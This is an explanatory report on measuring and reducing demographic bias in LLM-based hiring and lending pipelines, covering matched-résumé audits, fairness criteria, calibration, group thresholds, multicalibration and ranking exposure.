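# Reducing demographic bias in LLM decision pipelines: changing the model versus controlling the system around it

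## How an LLM decision pipeline works and how bias in it is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then read a document and write an answer about it. Recruitment platforms, employers and lenders use them to sort people. An LLM may help decide which applicants appear in a search, score an applicant's file, or write the summary that a recruiter reads. Such a system has demographic bias when its outputs differ by race, gender, age or other group, so that some people lose a chance at a job or a loan. Developers try to reduce this bias in two main ways. One is to change the model through its training data, parameters or internal computations. The other is to leave the model as it is and control what goes into it and what happens to its answers.

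Which approach helps depends on where in the system the difference arises and what kind of difference it is. A *decision pipeline* is the whole chain from application to outcome. The example below is a job application because most of the research concerns hiring, but the same measurements apply to a loan application.

### One application, from upload to recruiter

Suppose a company advertises for a data analyst and has several thousand résumés on file. No recruiter will read them all, so the first stage is a search. An embedding model, a relative of the LLM, turns the advertisement and each résumé into long lists of numbers, and software measures how closely each résumé's list points in the same direction as the advertisement's (the cosine similarity). Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, built a test pipeline of this kind after interviewing several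 corporations that use LLMs in hiring. A résumé's rank there is one plus the number of résumés more similar to the advertisement, and only the top *n* go forward. For everyone else the application ends at this point, before any LLM has summarised or scored it. (Whether a name alone can push someone out of the top *n* is a question for the experiments on multi-stage pipelines.)

*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complicated system, in production at the job site Indeed, that helps recruiters find people to contact. An LLM turns the recruiter's requirements into structured search queries, which return thousands of candidates. An LLM also splits the job description into required and preferred criteria. In an older version of the system, the LLM then judged each candidate against each criterion, on a scale from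 explicitly satisfied to not met. Software converted those judgements into fixed numbers, calculated a weighted sum for each candidate, and dropped everyone below a threshold.

Wang and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a small model that they fine-tuned, meaning that they trained an existing model further on examples of the task. It reads the criteria and the candidate's profile and grades the match from 1 to 5. The software ignores which grade the model would most likely print and uses the probability $p_k$ that the model assigns to each grade $k$:

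$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

A candidate with probability 0.1 on grade 3, 0.6 on grade 4 and 0.3 on grade 5 therefore scores 4.2. This score measures relevance, not the probability that the candidate is qualified, because a top grade required the candidate to suit the employer and the job to suit the candidate's likely interests. The training grades came largely from another LLM, so any demographic pattern in that model's judgements could pass into the scorer.

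After scoring, Indeed's system re-ranks the leading candidates as a list and attaches short written comments for the recruiter. Other products have the LLM summarize each résumé, and a busy recruiter may read the summary instead of the original. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 representative works on recruitment systems and found that production pipelines still use keyword search, hard filters and human review alongside the newer models. None of the 40 establishes that a system can safely make the final employment decision alone.

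Three parties control parts of this pipeline. The *model provider* (such as OpenAI, or Alibaba for the Qwen models) controls the original training. The *software vendor* picks the models, writes the prompts, and builds the search, the scoring formula and the ranking. The *employer* writes the job requirements, may set the cut-off, and decides how much weight recruiters give the list.

A vendor's options depend heavily on whether the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and change its parameters, or closed-weight, meaning customers can use it only through the provider's interface. Indeed's engineers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 200,000 labelled pairs of jobs and candidates and deployed it. They could not apply their scoring formula to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 because the interface did not expose the controls and probabilities the formula needs. Fine-tuning a closed-weight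 model falls between these two cases. The engineers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, whose weights OpenAI keeps, but a customer doing this supplies examples and gets no access to the model's internals.

### Where each method acts

A *model-level intervention* changes the LLM's weights, training data or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). A *system-level control* changes what goes into the LLM or what people and software do with its outputs, without changing the LLM. An *anti-bias prompt*, an instruction to be fair or to ignore group membership, belongs in neither category because it does not alter the model and nothing forces the output to comply.

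| Method | Kind | What it changes | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Model-level | The examples from which the search or scoring model learns | Provider; a vendor that trains its own model |
| Fine-tuning | Model-level | The weights, using examples of the desired answers | Provider; vendor with open weights or a hosted service |
| Preference training | Model-level | The weights, using comparisons of better and worse answers | Provider; vendor with open weights or a hosted service |
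| Activation editing | Model-level | Internal representations while the model runs | Whoever runs the model with access to its internals |
| Anti-bias prompt | Neither | The instructions at the scoring or summary stage | Vendor; employer, if the product allows it |
| Name removal | System-level | The text that enters the search or the LLM | Vendor or employer |
| Calibration | System-level | The number attached to a score, so that it matches observed outcomes | Vendor or employer with outcome data |
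| Threshold | System-level | The score a candidate needs to go forward | Vendor or employer |
| Ranking constraint | System-level | How groups must appear, or how much attention they must get, in the list | Vendor, sometimes at the employer's request |

The older machine-learning literature classifies the same methods by when they are applied. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) describes the usual scheme: pre-processing cleans or reweights the training data, in-processing adds a fairness constraint to the training objective, and post-processing adjusts the outputs of a finished model. In this report's terms, pre-processing and in-processing are model-level methods. Removing names from a file before the LLM reads it is a system-level control, not pre-processing in this sense, because it doesn't change the training data.

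Xian and colleagues also explain why post-processing attracts so much interest. Most fairness algorithms applied to LLMs need the model's weights or internal representations, which providers of closed-weight models withhold, so developers can work only with the prompt and the output. Prompting for fairness can work, but its effects vary with the phrasing, and when a prompt fails, the developer mostly has to find a better one by trial and error. Adjusting outputs gives the developer a quantity to measure and correct, but it requires labelled data. Xian and colleagues advise refitting an LLM's raw probabilities on examples with known answers before using them, because the raw probabilities may fit the model's training text better than the task.

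Methods also differ in whether they use a person's group membership when the decision is made. Those that do, such as a separate cut-off for each group, are *group-aware*. The rest are *group-blind*, including a single cut-off for everyone and a model that was trained with group labels but does not receive them afterwards. This distinction is important in law.

### Matched files and the counterfactual gap

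One way to look for bias is to send two files that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, and see whether the outcomes differ. The difference in outcomes is called the *counterfactual gap*. Economists developed this method, called a *correspondence audit*, to study human employers. Because the experimenter writes the files and assigns the names, no hidden difference in education or experience can explain the result.

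In the best-known example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), résumés with distinctively white names such as Emily and Greg drew 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with distinctively Black names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The gap was about 3.2 percentage points.

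In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported a far larger version of this experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers, covering up to 125 entry-level jobs per company. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the average contact rate for Black applicants. Men and women fared equally on average, but some companies favoured men and others women, and the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

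These two experiments supply the human baseline that audits of LLMs copy. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the Kline design on fourteen models. Each model played a hiring manager, saw a job posting and one candidate profile, and answered yes or no to a phone screen. For each model there were 24,024 pairs in which only the name differed. The gap in percentage points is

$$\Delta = \big[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{white name}) - P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Black name})\big]\times 100.$$

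GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, had a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names, about the size of the human gap. Every model from 2024 or later had either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. An LLM therefore does not necessarily have the bias found in the old field experiments, and a correction that favours Black applicants may widen a current model's gap. The test covers only the LLM's verdict on one candidate at a time, without a search stage, competition for places or a recruiter.

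An average gap can also hide decisions that changed with the name, because matched pairs favoring opposite groups cancel out. Only pairs that get different answers affect $\Delta$. For GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The difference, 510, divided by 24,024 gives the 2.12 points. If both counts had been 700, the gap would have been zero even though the name would have decided the outcome in 1,400 pairs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) documents résumé-scoring experiments in which changing the name moved some individual scores a long way while the differences between groups vanished.

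Some of that movement may have little to do with race or gender. The outputs of LLMs and embedding models can shift with almost any change to a text, including a typo. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also swapped names within a group, such as one white woman's name for another's, and made edits unrelated to names, such as swapping random characters. An auditor who skips this control risks treating general instability as discrimination. The instability is still a problem for the applicant, but it may need a different remedy.

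### Group disparity and the fairness criteria

The other measurement, *group disparity*, is the difference in outcomes between groups of real applicants, whatever its cause. It includes the effects of any unequal treatment by the model, differences in qualifications, differences in who applied, and the past actions of schools and employers.

Researchers have several definitions of what an absence of disparity would look like. Write $G$ for a person's group, $\hat{Y}=1$ if the pipeline selects them, $Y=1$ if they are in fact qualified, and $S$ for their score, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For any two groups $a$ and $b$:

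*Statistical parity* requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=b)$$

*Equal opportunity* requires equal selection rates among the qualified, in other words equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=b)$$

In studies where a positive prediction, such as a fraud flag, harms the person, the corresponding requirement is equal false positive rates. This means that people who have done nothing wrong should be equally likely to be flagged in each group.

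*Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates together:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,\,G=a)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,\,G=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

*Calibration within groups* concerns the score rather than the decision. Among people with a score of $s$, a share $s$ should turn out to be qualified, in every group $g$:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=g)=s$$

A score of 0.8 then means the same thing whoever receives it. These criteria generally conflict when groups differ in their share of qualified people, and the next section explains how.

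US employment practice uses a rougher yardstick, the *four-fifths ratio*:

$$\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the group with the highest rate}}$$

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are in the regulations of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. Sample size matters for software audits because they often split applicants by race, gender and age at once, which can leave small subgroups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that fixed cut-offs frequently flag noise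 in these subgroups while missing real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

The guidelines normally apply the ratio to the whole selection process first, and to individual components only if the whole process shows adverse impact. A search stage that screens out one group could therefore go unexamined if a later stage offset its effect.

The EEOC plans to finalize their rescission in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would leave in place the statute behind them, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, under which employers can be liable for practices with unequal effects.

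Studies use different measures partly because each needs different data. A counterfactual audit needs only invented files. Selection rates need real applicants and their group membership, which employers may not hold. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration also need data on who was qualified, and an employer rarely learns that about the people it turned away. Clicks and applications are often used as stand-ins for qualification, but Zhao and Wei warn that they mix up who saw the job, who wanted it and who could do it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that the standard fairness toolkits are designed for labelled data from a real population and have no built-in support for matched pairs.

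### When the two measurements disagree

A small example makes the difference concrete, and the theory sections use it too. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each. In A, 50 people have a true 0.8 chance of being qualified and the other 50 have a 0.2 chance. In B, 20 people have the 0.8 chance and 80 have the 0.2 chance. The expected numbers of qualified applicants are

$$A:\ 50(0.8)+50(0.2)=50 \qquad\qquad B:\ 20(0.8)+80(0.2)=32.$$

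Suppose each file contains everything relevant to the person's chance, so the name adds no information. An LLM scores every file correctly, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 0.8, which is 50 people from A and 20 from B. The selection-rate ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4, far below four-fifths. But if an auditor changes the name on any file, the decision stays the same. The counterfactual gap is therefore zero, and changing how the model responds to names would not close the disparity.

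Suppose the employer insists on 50 interviews from each group. It takes the same 50 people from A. From B it takes the 20 strong candidates and picks 30 more at random from the other 80. Selection rates are now equal and the ratio is 1. But a file with a 0.2 chance is never picked for an interview if it comes from A, and has a 37.5% probability of being picked if it comes from B. The employer has removed the group disparity but created a large counterfactual gap, because moving a file from A to B raises its probability of an interview by about 24 percentage points, averaged over all 200 files.

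This can happen without a quota. If one group's files were stronger, a model that marked that group down could also produce equal selection rates, and a check of those rates would not reveal the bias. Ferrara describes a subtler version, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel out.

Real files make the separation harder, because a name is rarely the only clue to group membership. A college, a neighbourhood or a club can be a *proxy*, a feature from which someone could infer the group. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, split the effect of group membership on a résumé score into three parts:

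$$\text{total effect}=\text{direct effect}+\text{effect through qualifications}+\text{effect through proxies}$$

They built 60,800 synthetic résumés from US population statistics so that education, experience, names and home states are correlated roughly as they are among real workers. They treat education and experience as qualifications, and names and home states as proxies, but acknowledge that others could draw the line elsewhere. A degree, for example, may be relevant to the job and also reflect unequal access to college. An audit that changes the name but not the address measures only part of the proxy effect. A comparison of selection rates combines all three effects with any other differences between the groups and cannot separate them.

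## Theory: what calibrating scores and setting thresholds can guarantee

In the example of the 200 applicants, every score equalled the applicant's true chance of being qualified. This is rarely true of LLM scores. Even if a prompt asks for a probability, the number the model gives need not match how often applicants with that score turn out to be qualified. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore means little until the scores have been calibrated against actual outcomes.

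### Turning a score into a probability

Calibration methods learn that connection from past applicants whose outcomes the employer knows. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, describe two standard ones. *Platt scaling* passes the raw score $s$ through an S-shaped curve:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Software chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Estimating two numbers takes little data, but the fit is poor if the real relationship has another shape. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being qualified. Suppose equal numbers of past applicants scored 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and 20%, 50%, 40% and 80% of them were qualified. The drop from 50% to 40% breaks the assumption, so the method assigns 45% to both 3.5 and 4. Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling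 but needs more data.

Both methods keep applicants in the same order, apart from creating ties. Calibration therefore barely changes who gets an interview if the employer has a fixed number of interviews and uses one curve for everybody. Calibration matters more when the cut-off is a fixed probability, or when the vendor fits a separate curve for each group. Separate curves can move one group's applicants past the other's, which is how group-wise calibration corrects a model that scores one group too low. This version is group-aware and needs enough past outcomes from each group, because a curve fitted to too few people would mostly follow noise.

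A separate calibration step is sometimes unnecessary. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that when developers train a model to predict an outcome with no fairness constraint, low prediction error often brings calibration within groups. This result doesn't cover an LLM that is only prompted for a score, since nobody has trained it on the employer's outcomes.

### What calibration repairs

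With correct scores, a cut-off of 0.5 selects the same 50 people from A and 20 from B as before. In each group 80% of them are qualified, which makes 40 of the 50 qualified people in A but only 16 of the 32 in B:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_A=\tfrac{40}{50}=80\%,\quad \mathrm{TPR}_B=\tfrac{16}{32}=50\%,\qquad \mathrm{FPR}_A=\tfrac{10}{50}=20\%,\quad \mathrm{FPR}_B=\tfrac{4}{68}=5.9\%$$

(TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.) A qualified person from B is much more likely to miss out than a qualified person from A, even though a score means the same thing in both groups. This is because half of B's qualified members, but only a fifth of A's, are among the people with a 0.2 chance of being qualified, where nothing in the file distinguishes the qualified from the unqualified.

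Now suppose the LLM wrongly gives B's 20 strong candidates a score of 0.4, so nobody from B gets an interview. The mistake would be visible in past outcomes, because 80% of people in B who score 0.4 turn out to be qualified. Group-wise recalibration raises the 20 candidates' scores to 0.8 and restores their interviews.

One curve for everybody would work equally well here, because nobody in A scores 0.4. But if A also had 80 people who scored 0.4 and had a true 0.4 chance of being qualified, 48 of the 100 people at 0.4 would be qualified. The common curve would then move all 100 to 0.48, leaving B's strong candidates below the cut-off.

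Recalibration brings the ratio of selection rates back to 0.4 but no higher, because it corrects the scoring error without changing the difference in *base rates*, the share of each group that is qualified (50% in A and 32% in B).

Calibration also can't correct errors in the outcome records it uses. Suppose supervisors recognise only half of the good workers from B. The records then show a 40% success rate for B's strong candidates, so calibration assigns them 0.4, the same mistake it was supposed to remove. A check against the same records would find the scores perfectly calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, raises this problem for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, because the data only record who was caught. The paper cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded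 as not reoffending may have done so. If the police catch one group more often than another, fairness tests on these data can mislead.

### Why the criteria conflict

Much of the theory grew out of a dispute over one such score, COMPAS, which US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Critics replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to show that both findings were correct, and that a calibrated score can be expected to produce such a gap when the groups reoffend at different rates (here 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants).

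The argument takes a few lines. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of selected people who are in fact positive (qualified, or in the COMPAS case reoffending). As fractions of the whole group, $p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$ are selected correctly and $(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$ wrongly. The ratio of wrong to correct selections must equal $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$, so

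$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. The only other assumption is that some selections are wrong, because with a PPV of 1 every FPR is zero. The 200 applicants fit the formula. PPV is 0.8 in both groups, and the right-hand side is $1\times0.25\times0.8=0.20$ for A and $0.47\times0.25\times0.5=0.059$ for B.

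A designer can therefore equalise any two of the three quantities but has to let the third differ. In the Broward County data, equalising both PPV and the false positive rate would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases it is better to let PPV differ and equalise both error rates, which a designer can do by setting a different cut-off for each group.

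Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. It considers three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof assumes that each file has a true probability and that group membership adds nothing once the file is known. This assumption is undemanding, since the file may itself reveal the group. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a recruiter's judgement as much as to an LLM's.

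Call the average score of unqualified people $x$ and that of qualified people $y$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate:

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups but $p$ is not, the equation can hold for both only when $y=1$ and $x=0$, which is perfect prediction. Among the 200 applicants, the average score for qualified people is 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, and for unqualified people it is 0.32 and 0.24. The first line of the proof also shows why calibrated scores can't have equal averages across groups, a form of statistical parity, when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

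None of this settles which condition should be relaxed. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) argues that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. In its example, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days a 0.8 chance of rain in one city and a 0.2 chance in another, and it rains on eight and two days respectively. The sunny days in the first city had a much higher forecast chance of rain than those in the second, but nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be sunny. Hiring is different because an employer who can't tell which of 80 applicants are qualified can often find out more, for instance with a work sample.

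### Separate thresholds and lotteries

That possibility is part of the case for equalized odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a post-processing method that achieves it for any finished score. Using labelled data, the designer calculates the false and true positive rates that each possible cut-off would produce in each group. Plotted against each other, these pairs of rates form the group's *ROC curve*. The designer then chooses the pair with the lowest expected loss from mistakes among those both groups can reach, and sets each group's cut-off to produce it.

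The curves may meet only where the employer interviews everyone or no one. This is the case for the 200 applicants. The only cut-off that separates strong from weak candidates gives A a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%, while B's rates are 5.9% and 50%. However, choosing randomly between two cut-offs can achieve any point on the straight line between their rates. If a wasted interview is as bad as a missed qualified applicant, the best point that both groups can reach is a false positive rate of 13.5% and a true positive rate of 54.1%. The employer reaches it by interviewing each strong candidate from A with probability 0.68, every strong candidate from B, and each weak candidate from B with probability 0.08. This results in about 34 interviews in A and 26 in B, and about 44 of the people interviewed are qualified.

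So a third of A's strong candidates would lose their interviews by lottery. The rule creates a counterfactual gap, as the quota of 50 interviews per group does. Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because only the true positive rates have to match. When scores vary continuously, one fixed cut-off per group achieves this without a lottery. Both methods are group-aware, and whether an employer may use them depends on the law covered in a later section.

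Hardt and colleagues defend the cost on the ground that it falls on the right party. Under equalized odds a decision-maker can do no better overall than its predictions for the worst-predicted group allow, so it has a reason to collect better information about that group. They also proved something that bears on the choice between changing a model and adjusting its outputs. If a score is the best possible prediction from the file and the group, then adjusting it afterwards gives a decision rule as good as any that satisfies the criterion. Retraining under a fairness constraint could not beat it. If the score is only close to the best, the loss is small in proportion. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the score, and a cut-off can't separate strong from weak candidates to whom the LLM gave the same number. (The framework of Xian and colleagues, which comes up with the comparisons on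 known outcomes, applies post-processing to LLM outputs.)

Such statistics also cannot always reveal whether a score relies on group membership. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that most people would judge differently. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership itself, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only income, which is correlated with group membership and directly affects whether someone repays a loan. The paper constructs a case of each in which scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution, so no test based on those three can distinguish them. This is a good reason to run matched-file audits even when outcome data are available.

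*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that, despite the impossibility results, a calibrated score given to a rational decision-maker can lead to decisions with equal error rates. In the example of the 200 applicants, suppose the designer holds the lottery in advance and publishes only blurred scores. In A, the 34 people selected get 0.8 and everyone else gets 0.35, while in B, the 26 people selected get 0.65 and everyone else gets 0.2. Each score is the true success rate of the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated, and an employer who applies a single cut-off of 0.5 to everyone achieves equalized odds. This contradicts neither theorem, because PPV differs between the groups (0.8 and 0.65) and so do the average scores of qualified people. But the lottery still affects who is selected, and the designer has hidden it from the employer by discarding accurate information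 about many of the applicants.

Pleiss and colleagues kept calibration but relaxed equalized odds. They found that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error condition at a time, such as equal average scores among qualified people. To meet that condition, the designer makes predictions worse for the better-predicted group by replacing the scores of a random share of its members with the group's base rate. They proved that no calibrated method can meet the condition with fewer errors unless someone finds a better predictor for the other group.

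The method can erase all the information in a group's scores. To equalise the average score of qualified people among the 200 applicants, the designer would have to give all 100 people in A a score of 0.5. To equalise it for unqualified people, the designer would have to give everyone in B a score of 0.32. Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three real datasets. On income data, equalising one error rate between men and women widened the gap in the other. On heart-disease data, the method did little harm because the groups were already nearly equal. On COMPAS data it was impossible, since even erasing all the information about one group would not have been enough. Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates, and see more promise in better data or features for the group with the worse predictions.

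### The price of equal selection rates

Statistical parity asks for something else again. Suppose the employer has exactly 70 places. Taking the 70 strong candidates gives $70\times0.8=56$ expected qualified people. Taking 35 from each group means 35 strong candidates from A, and from B all 20 strong ones plus 15 weak ones:

$$35(0.8)+20(0.8)+15(0.2)=28+16+3=47$$

Fifteen people with a 0.2 chance have replaced fifteen with a 0.8 chance, at a cost of 0.6 each, or nine in all.

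| Rule | Interviews, A / B | Expected qualified | TPR, A / B | FPR, A / B | PPV, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.5 | 50 / 20 | 56 | 80% / 50% | 20% / 5.9% | 80% / 80% |
| Equalized odds | 34 / 26 | 44 | 54% / 54% | 13.5% / 13.5% | 80% / 65% |
| 35 from each group | 35 / 35 | 47 | 56% / 59% | 14% / 23.5% | 80% / 54% |

The nine are a real loss if the scores are right. Hardt and colleagues point out that when base rates differ, requiring equal selection rates rules out even a perfect predictor. They add that a decision-maker can meet the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, which is likely when there is little data on the second group.

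If the outcome records are wrong, equal selection rates can appear to reduce the number of qualified people selected even when they don't. Suppose A and B each have 50 strong candidates, but supervisors again credit only half of B's good workers. Scores fitted to those records give B's strong candidates 0.4 and its weak ones 0.1. Filling 70 places by score takes 50 people from A and 20 from B, for an expected $40+8=48$ qualified people according to the records. Choosing 35 from each group gives $28+14=42$, an apparent loss of six. In fact, all 70 people are strong candidates under either rule, and the expected number of qualified people is 56 both times. An employer who trusted the records would reject equal selection rates to avoid the apparent loss.

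Telling these two situations apart requires more than the scores and records. It requires evidence about how the outcomes were recorded, such as whether supervisors rate the same work differently. Even if the loss is real, it may still be justified. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who generally favour calibration, accept that preferential treatment may be appropriate where past discrimination produced the difference in the data, for example by lowering a group's salaries.

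### Multicalibration

Calibration within two large groups guarantees little to the individuals in them. Suppose the LLM gives everyone in B a score of 0.32. Exactly 32% of B is qualified, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but no one in B passes a cut-off of 0.5, and the 20 strong candidates are worse off than under any rule above. Recalibrating by group would leave these scores unchanged. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender could produce this pattern unintentionally by focusing on predicting repayment in the groups where it expects to earn more.

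Their remedy, *multicalibration*, requires scores to be calibrated, within a tolerance $\alpha$, on every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and need not be demographic. The collection might include everyone whose file matches some combination of four attributes. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from any score and round it into levels.
2. For every group in the collection and every score level, compare the score with the share of labelled people in that cell who are qualified.
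3. Pick a cell that is off by more than the tolerance, and move the scores in it to the observed share.
4. Repeat from step 2, since a correction in one group can disturb another that overlaps with it. Stop when no cell is off by more than the tolerance.

Suppose B's 20 strong candidates hold a certificate that the others lack, and the collection contains both "B with certificate" and "B". In the first round, the cell "B with certificate, score 0.32" has a success rate of 80%, so its score moves to 0.8. In the second, the members of B still at 0.32 have a success rate of 20%, so their scores move to 0.2, which restores the correct scores for everyone in B. If nothing in the files had distinguished the strong candidates, no algorithm could have identified them.

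The procedure has to end because each correction reduces the squared error of the scores. For the same reason, fairness in this sense costs almost no accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the squared error exceeds that of the best comparison model by less than $6\alpha$, and that large corrections are improvements. The price is paid in data. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, the number of labelled people that suffices is of the order

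$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

Adding groups raises this figure only slightly, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. Multicalibration also carries over any bias in the labels. It guards against problems that arise when a model learns from data, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that it does not address unfairness in the data themselves.

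### Groups that are only implicit in the text

All of this assumes that someone can list the groups. When an LLM reads free text, the people it misjudges may share a writing style or a type of career that no database field records. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't correct these errors, because they adjust equal scores equally. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained a model to place texts with similar errors close together, then averaged the errors in each neighbourhood. Across twelve LLMs and four benchmarks, they often found regions of overconfidence and underconfidence that cancelled out in the overall figures, though some models had much the same bias in every region. Correcting scores region by region worked best where the errors varied most.

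*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to LLMs that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges tend to favour answers because of their position, their length, or the family of models that wrote them. The method, CallM, gives the multicalibration algorithm the judge's confidence and an embedding of the two answers, without specifying any of these biases. The bias that can remain in a group depends largely on the product of how much of the judge's error and how much of the group membership the embedding fails to capture. This product is small if either factor is small, so an embedding that captures the pattern of errors can limit the bias in a group even if it doesn't reveal who belongs to that group.

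In tests on five datasets, CallM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. It reduced error by a median of about 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for model-family bias, and raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. Telling the algorithm which group each example belonged to reduced error further, by an average of about 32% for length bias. This agrees with the theory, in which specifying a group removes the part of the bound that comes from gaps in the embedding.

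Calibration groups can also be based on features of the model's written reasoning. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) estimated how likely an LLM's answers were to be correct. For computer-security questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, the estimates looked accurate overall, since they averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning compared several plausible answers, versus 90.6% when it did not. Adding groups based on such features reduced squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with calibrating by topic alone.

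None of these three studies tested demographic groups, so they offer a method for hiring but no evidence that it works there. A vendor with no records of race or gender could multicalibrate its scores on résumé embeddings, and this might protect groups the vendor can't identify. To find out whether it did, the vendor would still need group labels for a test sample and outcomes from the kind of job in question. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor fitted to trivia questions may fail on politics, and a correction learned from data analysts could likewise fail on nurses.

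## Theory: how ranking constraints work

A recruiter who searches a candidate database usually gets an ordered list. Moving one person up the list moves someone else down, whereas with a fixed cut-off, one applicant's result doesn't depend on anyone else's. People near the top of the list also get more attention than people further down. Fairness measures designed for yes-or-no decisions can miss these effects. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, ranked 100 synthetic candidates before and after adding demographic details to their files. Changes in scores, shortlist membership and error rates stayed within preset tolerances, but a measure of how many places candidates moved gave borderline results.

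Each group's share can also change along a list. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) reports a search for economists on the job site XING in which women made up 27% of the first 40 results but only one of the first ten. A recruiter who stopped after ten results would have seen a smaller share of women than one who read all 40.

### Exposure

*Exposure* is the attention a candidate can expect from their position in the list. Researchers usually assume that it falls with rank $r$ as

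$$v(r)=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)}.$$

First place is worth 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29.

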